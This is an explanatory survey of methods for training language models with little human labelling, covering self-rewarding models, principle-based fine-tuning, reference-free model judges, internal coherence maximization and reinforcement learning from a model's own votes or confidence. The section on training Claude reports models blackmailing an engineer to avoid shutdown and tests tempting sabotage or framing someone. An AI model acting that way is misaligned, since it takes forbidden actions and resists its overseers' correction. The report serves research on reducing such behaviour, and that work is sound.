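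Adding the judging examples had made no difference to the quality of the model's replies, but the two self-rewarding rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as judge. Average reply length more than doubled over the same rounds, which may explain some of the gain, since judges tend to favour long replies. In a small blind test, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, which suggested to Yuan and colleagues that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

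The original paper describes its seed data as human-annotated, but *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the method as achieving self-improvement "without the need for human annotation". Other successors added supervision. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) started from a Llama 3 model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, and reused the judging examples built from human rankings. For mathematics, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) added annotated examples of how to judge a solution step by step.

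Sun and colleagues say they used "fewer than 300 lines" of human annotation for Dromedary, compared with at least 50,000 annotations for earlier assistants. The base model generated about 367,000 more prompts from the 195 seed prompts. It then answered each one with the 16 principles and five worked examples in its context, first noting which principles applied. For the dog prompt, it might note the principle against helping with illegal or immoral acts and then decline. Sun and colleagues then removed the principles and fine-tuned the base model on 258,878 of these prompts and replies, so that it would follow the principles without seeing them.

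The count of 300 lines leaves out 910 short examples, taken from another project, that taught the model its identity. It also leaves out an instruction that made replies longer and two sample conversations used in one evaluation. These omissions are small. A more serious problem is that line counts are a poor measure of supervision, because a principle can affect tens of thousands of examples while a label affects only one. The principles also contained other people's experience, since Sun and colleagues drew on Constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and published research on which instructions improve a model's answers. Researchers usually establish such improvements with labelled tests.

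Even so, Dromedary shows how much a base model can do with a few pages of guidance. On a benchmark of paired replies, it chose the more harmless one 91% of the time, compared with 71% for the base model. Accuracy on honesty rose only from 72% to 74%, although several principles dealt with admitting ignorance. Sun and colleagues also found that the model sometimes violated its principles by making up information, and they acknowledge that people who write principles can't anticipate every situation.

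### Model judges without an answer key

All three methods rely on a model to recognise a good reply, usually without a correct one for comparison. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. The study used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark and 160 new ones on business and finance, which took about an hour each to create. Six models answered the questions, and three analysts graded each of the 1,200 responses.

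Each judge then graded the responses under three conditions: with no reference answer, with a reference it had written itself, and with one written or corrected by a person. The table shows the judges' agreement with the analysts.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
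| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | No | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

A high overall score can hide this weakness if the judge can answer most of the questions. The weakness also makes a judge less useful as the questions get harder, or as the model under test overtakes it. Giving the judge a human-written reference answer removed most of the difference. With these references, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more than GPT-4o did with machine-written ones. The experiment may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the analysts graded with the same reference answers.

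Those judges are now old, but more recent work has found similar problems. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) found in three languages that judges without a reference answer gave wrong answers too much credit. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a check against a sample of human judgments generally supported the changes.

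A reference answer is less useful when a question has many good answers, as with the dog prompt. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect answers, was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. Some of the gain from the reference answer is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference. When the task was to find errors in summaries, a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring rules. For open-ended behaviour, people therefore have to supply principles or a scoring guide, and the judge has to interpret them.

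Judges also don't always use the human input they receive. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to grade by the replacements. This would help if the reference were wrong, but it would prevent people from correcting a judge that was wrong.

Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one specialised judging model made on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors could be faults in the human labels. If the labels are correct, a panel's agreement is weak evidence that its verdict is right,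 and the same concern applies to methods that reward a model for matching the majority of its own answers.

### What carried over in training Claude

Anthropic has since tested how well training on written principles generalises to situations unlike the training examples. In an earlier study, models acting as agents in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. Its main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

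| Training material for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (text fragments) | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

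In the advice conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. A user might ask whether to let software defend a power grid without waiting for human approval. These conversations look much less like the tests, but they worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. They also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour.

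Training on scenarios like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour on the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues think such training fixes only a symptom, because it teaches a model what to do in one kind of scenario but not why. In the plain version of the data, the AI often ignored the chance to misbehave, so the text contained little reasoning that could apply elsewhere. Training on scenarios like those in a test also makes a low score on that test weaker evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

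One experiment supports the idea that the reasons matter. To produce the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each reply using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to the rate with no added training. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because training on even the large set of test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning gave worse audit results than training on the advice set. Greater variety in the training data, or less similarity to the tests, may also help. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

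They also trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution, such as imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to target blackmail. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the original model treated the test as the opening of a drama and continued it as science fiction often does. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

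Models wrote almost all of this training text, using stories, documents and rewritten advice to apply the human-written constitution to new situations. Researchers also supplied instructions that encouraged honesty and deference to human decisions, and notes on how to make the prompts realistic. They started the advice conversations by giving the model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, namely a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests.

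Kutasov and colleagues then tried many versions of the data and compared their scores on the misbehaviour tests. The advice conversations and stories were quite different from those tests, but the scores still influenced which material the researchers preferred. The broader audit is therefore a better check on whether good behaviour carries over. It also covers a finite list of failures, though, and the researchers write that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their evaluations don't detect.

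## Internal coherence maximization: fine-tuning on labels the model made itself

In internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in January 2026, a base model labels a whole dataset together, whereas the feedback model in Constitutional AI judges each pair of replies separately. ICM is based on the idea that correct labels fit together better than incorrect ones. A developer then fine-tunes the base model on its own labels or puts them in its prompt as worked examples. On several benchmarks, this worked about as well as using the benchmark's own answers.

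### How ICM scores a set of labels

Each example ends in a claim that is either true or false, such as a proposed solution in a mathematics dataset or "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" in a dataset of chat replies. ICM labels every claim and scores the whole set of labels on two quantities.

Mutual predictability, P, measures how well the base model can guess each label from all the others. For one example, the program fills the prompt with the other examples and their labels, adds the example in question, and records the probability that the model gives to its current label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

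P = sum over examples of log p(this label | this example and all the other labelled examples)

P is never above zero, and a value near zero means that the labels are easy to guess from one another.

The second quantity, I, counts contradictions. A consistency function takes two labelled examples and checks whether both labels can be right. For mathematics and for TruthfulQA, the rule is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The combined score is

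U = α × P − I

where α is a weight that Wen and colleagues usually set to 50.

Counting contradictions is meant to stop the search from giving every example the same label. If every example in the prompt is labeled "true", the model will confidently predict "true" for the next one, so P is high although the labels are useless. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules, the search nearly always ended this way on Alpaca, a dataset of paired chat replies, but rarely on TruthfulQA.

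The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4, which leaves four of the sixteen possible sets of labels. The table compares three of these with the shortcut, using invented probabilities.

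| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label given the rest | P | I | Score with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third row labels both honesty and hacking tests as harmless. No familiar concept fits both, so the labels don't predict one another. The second row is coherent because someone who misread "harmless" as "harmful" would label the statements that way. The rules can't distinguish it from the first row, but the base model can, because it has learned what "harmless" means. ICM avoids the orientation problem of CCS for the same reason, since its labels are the words "true" and "false" attached to a sentence that the model can read.

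In the last row, the shortcut scores higher than the correct labels even after the penalty. I is 4 because the formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders. With α at 50, one contradictory pair lowers the score by two points, about as much as a 4% fall in the probability of a single label. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions in place, so they added a separate step to repair them.

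### The search

A thousand true-or-false labels have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, so ICM searches for a good set of labels instead of the best one. It begins by labelling eight examples at random. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the labels so far, repairs any contradictions, and decides whether to keep the result. The example may already have a label, so the search can undo earlier mistakes. An unlabelled example that shares a consistency rule with a labelled one, such as another solution to the same problem, is perhaps 100 times as likely to be picked as usual.

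To repair a contradiction, the program takes two conflicting examples, tries every consistent way of labelling them and keeps the highest-scoring one. It does this before deciding whether to keep a new label, because a correct label may contradict several wrong ones already in the set, and without the repair the program would probably reject the correct one.

If the score rises, the program keeps the change. If it falls by d points, the program keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by five points has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. This technique, called simulated annealing, lets the search leave a poor set of labels early on and makes it stricter later. On average, ICM needed between two and four steps per example.

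### Results against golden and human labels

Wen and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics dataset GSM8K and the one with 70 billion for the other datasets. Training sets had about 2,000 to 2,600 examples. The table gives test accuracy with labels from four sources.

| Task | Golden labels (%) | ICM (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) | Crowdworkers' labels (%) |
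|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | – |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | – |
| Alpaca: which reply is better? | – | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| Blog posts: which author is a man? | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | – |

ICM came within about a point of golden labels on every task that had them, and it beat CCS by at least ten points on the three tasks where Wen and colleagues compared the two. It also beat labels from GPT-4o, a much more heavily trained model.

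On Alpaca, ICM outperformed a model trained on human labels that each came from one person. Each test answer was the majority vote of four people, so ICM was better at predicting the majority's view. The test still defined success as agreement with that human majority.

The blog posts are a better test of whether ICM can go beyond what people can label, because the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. ICM scored about 80%, while the five human readers scored 60%, and 53.8% on the posts whose labels went into the prompt.

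Wen and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply tolerant of label errors. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors worked much less well. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. Training on a mistake that the model would have made anyway does little damage. That helps on a benchmark where the model is mostly right, but a misconception the model holds consistently would not lower ICM's coherence score.

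### A Claude assistant with a reward model as judge

For a larger test, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant. They built 5,000 comparisons from production training data, each with the claim that one output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. The base version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the comparisons, and the researchers fine-tuned a reward model on those labels. They then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning against this reward model, over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction-following. They trained a second assistant the same way, except that its reward model learned from production-grade human labels.

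The production examples were too long to fit into one prompt, so this experiment used a variant of ICM. It starts from the model's own guesses rather than random labels and splits the data into parts. For each part, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the other parts and uses that copy to relabel the part. Where labels conflict, it keeps the one with the highest confidence and changes the others to be consistent with it.

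The two assistants had similar average scores. The one trained with ICM did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, and on chat it learned up to 2.5 times as fast. A production-grade reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored their replies, and no person compared them. Companies normally train such reward models on people's preferences. The ICM assistant's training didn't use this reward model, so the assistant learned without human labels of its replies. But the evidence that it is as good as the other assistant depends on a model that probably learned from human labels. That model may also share blind spots with both assistants, because all three come from the same family.

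A direct test of the reward models was less favourable to ICM. On RewardBench, a set of paired replies with known answers, the ICM reward model averaged 79% accuracy, and the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better. On two difficult subsets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the human-supervised one reached 66%. ICM did better when human labels were scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, it beat training on 512 human labels by 6%.

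The first version of the paper used Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that both the reward model and the assistant outperformed their human-supervised counterparts. The advantage disappeared with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Two models can't establish a trend, but this result goes against the hope that human labels matter less as models improve. Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human supervision once models are much better than people at the tasks.

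### The task sentence and the poems about the sun

The clearest supervision in ICM is the sentence that names the target, though writing it doesn't require judging any replies. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the first version, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs human input, such as a task description or a constitution, because ICM alone gives limited control over the resulting model. A commenter who was replicating the work responded to the announcement by Wen and colleagues that words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness", together with the consistency rules, explained much of its success.

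Wen and colleagues designed one experiment to make ICM fail. They imagined a developer who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun. They counted that poem as the correct choice but described the task only as choosing the better poem, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The base model could presumably recognise the word "sun", but it lacked the information that this developer cared about it. ICM can elicit a concept that the model already associates with the task sentence, but it can't teach the model a fact about a particular person's taste. Asking "Which poem mentions the sun?" would probably have solved the problem, and a handful of labelled pairs might have too, but both are forms of supervision.

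The poem experiment is also relevant to the proof by Farquhar and colleagues that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the CCS loss. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as a remedy, and it rules out arbitrary labels like those in the third row of the table above. But labels based on whether a poem mentions the sun would probably be quite predictable too, once the prompt contained enough of them. Several sets of labels can be coherent, and the search tends to find one that the task sentence already suggests.

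### When the answer key decides which answers go together

ICM's consistency rules are general assumptions. For example, two replies can't each be better than the other, whatever they say. But applying a rule requires identifying which examples it covers. For GSM8K, a program can group the solutions by problem and compare their final numbers, which takes no mathematical knowledge. TruthfulQA is harder because its answers are sentences, and two differently worded answers can both be right.

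In a January 2026 follow-up study, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report that the ICM experiments took this grouping from the answer key. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't.

One TruthfulQA question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. The answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the answer key marks all four false. Under the grouping rule, ICM must give all four the same label. A model that knows London is a capital can reject that answer, so the other three are labeled false too, even if the model is unsure about Saint Petersburg. Labeling all four true would also be inconsistent, because the answers contradict one another.

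Four answers can be labeled in sixteen ways, so specifying their labels takes four bits. The grouping leaves only two possible labelings, so the answer key leaks three of those bits and ICM has to find only the fourth. For a question with n answers, the key leaks n − 1 bits.

The leak didn't necessarily produce most of the accuracy. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules on TruthfulQA, the results were only moderately worse. But the comparison with golden labels depends on a one-point difference, which a moderate benefit from the answer key could easily explain. Wen and colleagues had thought the results suspiciously good and reran the method on a copy of the data without labels. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code and a Claude model. Deleting the labels would reveal whether the program was reading them directly, but it wouldn't remove a grouping that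 somebody had already derived from them.

### Pairs, settings and random starts

The blog-post task used labels in a less obvious way. Every pair contained one post by a man and one by a woman, so building the pairs required knowing the authors' genders. If posts were paired at random from an evenly mixed collection, about half the pairs would have two authors of the same gender, and the question would have no right answer for those pairs. Balancing true and false claims in the comparison tasks required no labels, because each pair appears in both orders and exactly half the claims are therefore true whatever the answers are.

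Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered α from 50 to 20 or 30. Each new label adds a negative term to P, and a large α magnifies that term, so the search can end up rejecting most new labels. They made the change by looking at the speed of the search, which requires no knowledge of the answers, so it isn't supervision by the test used here. The default settings probably do involve supervision. Wen and colleagues report that a larger α usually gives better labels, and that starting with eight examples works better than starting with none or with all of them. They presumably learned this by checking accuracy on data with known answers. A later user can adopt these settings without any labeled data, but can't be sure they suit the new problem.

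The eight initial labels are not supervision, because they are random. Wen and colleagues also started the search with eight labels that were all wrong, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama on TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell only moderately, because the search can correct early labels as it adds others. TruthfulQA's grouping may have made those corrections easier.

### Simpler methods come close

In a follow-up, Shrivastava and colleagues studied which parts of ICM matter. For each method, they measured how much of the gap between using no examples and using golden labels it closes. If accuracy is 60% without examples and 80% with golden labels, a method that reaches 75% has closed three-quarters of the gap.

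| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A few examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency rules | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Examples with random labels show the model the task and the answer format, but don't indicate which answers are right. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of prompting with golden labels. On GSM8K, where golden labels helped more, they reached 68%, compared with at most about 61% for random labels.

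In bootstrapping, the model first labels a batch without any examples in its prompt, and eight of these guesses then serve as the prompt examples for a second batch. In the last round, 128 guesses from the second batch go into the prompt for the test questions. The version with consistency rules also resolves contradictions after each round in favor of the most confident answer in each group. Shrivastava and colleagues filled their prompts with equal numbers of "true" and "false" examples, which is a mild assumption about label balance.

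None of these methods directly maximises mutual predictability, although bootstrapping may increase it as a side effect. The follow-up team's mentor was at first impressed by the combination of consistency and mutual predictability, but later wrote in the comments on the ICM announcement that he had become more doubtful that mutual predictability was essential. The simple methods also need far less compute. Each ICM step runs the model once for every example already labelled, so labelling n examples takes at least n²/2 runs, or about 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end graphics processors to label 256 examples with ICM. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

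If random labels close more than half the gap, then much of what golden labels contributed was a demonstration of the task. A method can therefore match the performance of golden labels without recovering much of the information about which answers are correct.

Part of the gap may also have come from a formatting mistake. The original prompts ended with a space, after which Llama models tend to write a number instead of a word. Removing the space raised accuracy slightly without examples and by more with randomly labelled examples. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy without examples and about 78% with golden labels. Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% without examples. Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure why their figure is higher, though the prompt format may be part of the reason. On their figures, the base model without examples was already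 within about three points of the accuracy with golden labels, which left little for ICM to gain.

Golden labels regained their advantage when there were more of them. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many training examples as the ICM experiments used. Training on all of them, about 30,000, raised accuracy with golden labels by around ten points. The label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. They argue that the model learns something new from a large set of correct labels, while label-free methods can only bring out what it has already learned.

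They also warn that all these datasets have properties that make label-free methods look good. When Canavan and colleagues built datasets without those properties, they used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it was about as accurate and used much less compute.

### Knowing when to stop

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM itself, using the published code and settings that the original team confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and then drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them they had run into similar problems.

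In the Alpaca run, the labels are good at peak accuracy but become slightly worse than chance if the run continues. Someone with an answer key could stop at the peak, but without one there is no obvious sign that the run has passed it. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore thought it unfair to report the peak accuracy.

The same problem appears in a related method. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, study a quantity close to ICM's mutual predictability. Instead of conditioning each answer on all the others, they condition it only on the earlier ones:

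coherence = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

This sum is the logarithm of the joint probability that the model assigns to the whole set of answers. Those probabilities come from the model's earlier training, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that the supervision also comes from that training. They call the search unsupervised but the full pipeline "semi-supervised".

One of their examples shows how coherence and accuracy can differ. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody else uses it. Of the other 70%, half choose mustard for burgers and, independently, half choose ketchup for fries. The most likely pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, at 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. Individually, though, mustard and ketchup are each right for 35% of people, so the most coherent answers would be right less often than the best separate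 guesses.

Qiu and colleagues respond to the objection that maximizing coherence might lead to a consistent set of falsehoods, such as a conspiracy theory, by arguing that pretraining data contains too much accurate text for most such sets to score well. That is reasonable for well-documented subjects, but less reassuring for subjects where most of the text is wrong or hardly any exists.

In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a model with one billion parameters repeatedly answered 100 GSM8K questions, using its earlier answers as examples. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after forty rounds. Each run's best round averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through. Picking the best round from noisy results exaggerates the peak, but the ten-point gap suggests that many runs got worse before they ended. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy or readability begins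 to decline, which requires a way to measure that decline.

### Moral judgments and the values of groups

Other researchers have had more success with ICM. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei used it with four open models to label moral judgments, where golden labels are hard to define. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced verdicts on everyday behaviour such as quitting a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. Fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

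The results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral theory. On commonsense morality, ICM raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86% and Mistral 7B's from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, it raised their accuracy only from 52% to 60% and from 49% to 60%, respectively.

Accuracy here means agreement with the ETHICS annotators, who were recruited in the United States, Canada and Britain. The dataset excludes scenarios on which they disagreed too much. The remaining judgments are widely shared among English speakers, so they probably appear many times in a base model's training text. ICM's high scores show that it can recover such judgments, but not how it would label disputed ones.

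Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias, using 8,094 statements that a particular group has, or should have, a particular human right. Base models made errors on 12.0% of them, chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. These results are weaker evidence than they look because the test measures how consistently a model affirms each right for each group, so a program that always answered "true" would make no errors. Giving every example the same label is also a shortcut to a high mutual predictability score.

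Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict the views of particular groups, such as Nigerians or Republicans. A base model labelled survey questions or sample replies for each group, and a chat model then used them as examples. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ICM labels did about as well as golden ones:

| Dataset | Golden labels | ICM |
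|---|---|---|
| National opinions, 13 countries | 71.2% | 71.7% |
| US political affiliation | 81.0% | 81.9% |
| Preferred style of reply | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| Open-ended political answers (0–5) | 4.44 | 4.29 |

Mahbub and colleagues repeated the test with equally accurate but less coherent labels, which scored about eight points lower on the two surveys. They used the same search settings throughout, which counts in ICM's favour, though they warn that other subjects might need different settings. Their question set also depended on existing answers, because for the national survey they kept only questions that all 13 countries had answered and that had two or three options.

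Smaller models did less well. On the national survey, most recovered only half to two-thirds of the gain from golden labels, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of the four datasets. Even with the large Llama, ICM's examples didn't significantly help for Nigeria or Russia and lowered accuracy for Brazil.

For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Mahbub and colleagues added four human labels per country, choosing the questions on which ICM was least confident. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than thirty points, to 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. These figures come from a single random seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Choosing the questions by ICM's confidence required no labels, but Mahbub and colleagues identified the three countries by comparing ICM's predictions with survey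 results, which would not exist for a group that nobody had surveyed.

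## Reinforcement learning from a model's own votes or confidence

With ICM, a model labels a dataset and then trains on the labels. Reinforcement learning can merge the two steps, because a program can compute rewards from the model's answers during training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train models on mathematics. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't. In 2025 several groups replaced the key with a measure of how much the model's answers agreed with each other or how confident the model was in them. On some models this raised scores almost as much as training with the key did.

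### Three rewards without an answer key

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses a majority vote. The method samples 64 answers to a question from the model, takes the most common one as the label, and rewards the answers that match it. It repeats the vote as the model changes, so the labels can change. It is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

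The other two rewards use the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token as it writes. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, reward low entropy. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

H = −sum of p × log₂ p

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward "self-certainty", which measures how far the probabilities are from equal. With V tokens in the vocabulary,

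C = −(1/V) × sum of log₂(V × p)

The table shows both quantities for an invented vocabulary of two tokens.

| Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Self-certainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 2.33 |

Neither formula contains anything about the question, so confident nonsense scores as well as a confident proof.

Zuo et al. and Zhao et al. both train with GRPO, an algorithm that compares attempts at the same question. It subtracts the average reward for the group of attempts from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If three of four answers match the vote, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO turns them into +0.58 for each matching answer and −1.73 for the fourth. The update then makes the matching answers more likely.

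### What a vote strengthens

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote among three samples is right if at least two of them are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, a majority vote of three is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. If the chance is 0.4, the probability is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. Voting therefore helps a model that is usually right and hurts one that is usually wrong. If each round of training made single answers as accurate as the previous vote, the next two votes would be right 72% and 80% of the time in the first case, and 28% and 20% in the second. Sampling more answers lowers the first vote's accuracy further in the second case, to 15% with 25 answers.

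When there are many possible answers, the correct one only has to be more common than any other single answer to win the vote. It can win every vote even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the model's mistakes are scattered across different answers.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. Each idealised update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant factor. With a factor of 2, an answer that the model gives 40% of the time rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, whether or not it is correct. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely.

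To test whether real training behaves this way, He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer. It switched from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Training on one problem can still help with others. He et al. also trained on six problems for which the highest-rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. This may be why, on a set of contest problems, the average accuracy of single answers from Zuo et al.'s trained model was more than 20 points above that of the original model's majority vote.

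Zuo and colleagues give another reason why bad votes do limited damage. On AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest for secondary school students, one model's initial vote was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the voted label and correctly received a reward of 0. The 92% is less impressive given that the model was right about 13% of the time before training. Giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate, and the model would have learned nothing from it.

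### Gains on mathematics

All three groups tested their methods on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Model | Training problems | Before | After, without answers | After, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The 500 test questions | 46.7% | 83.4% | Similar |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | 7,500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Low entropy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35,000 | 43.8% | 70.8% | 71.8% |

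Self-certainty worked better than correct answers as a reward on one measure, a programming benchmark. After training on mathematics alone, the model's score rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with self-certainty, but was 8.5% with correct answers.

Some of the largest gains can't come from new mathematical knowledge. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B with self-certainty as the reward raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.2% to 71.1%. According to Zhao and colleagues, the original model produced repetitive text, so training presumably taught it to write readable solutions to problems it could already solve.

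Other models and tasks gained much less. When Agarwal and colleagues used low entropy to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its MATH-500 score rose from 40.6% to 41.0%, compared with 52.0% after training with correct answers. They also tried a task closer to alignment, predicting whether a person would agree with a statement given other things that person had said. Accuracy was 65.9% before training and at most 66.3% after. They concluded that a model's confidence is a poor guide to quality on such tasks.

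### Random and wrong rewards

If a reward without answers works almost as well as one with answers, the information in the reward may not matter much. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by deliberately making the reward worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with five rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
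| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model had favoured | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any final answer in a box, as the prompt requested | 13.8 |

A model rewarded by majority vote scored less than six points higher than one rewarded by coin flip, which contains no information about mathematics. Random labels in ICM's prompts had an effect similar to the coin flip's.

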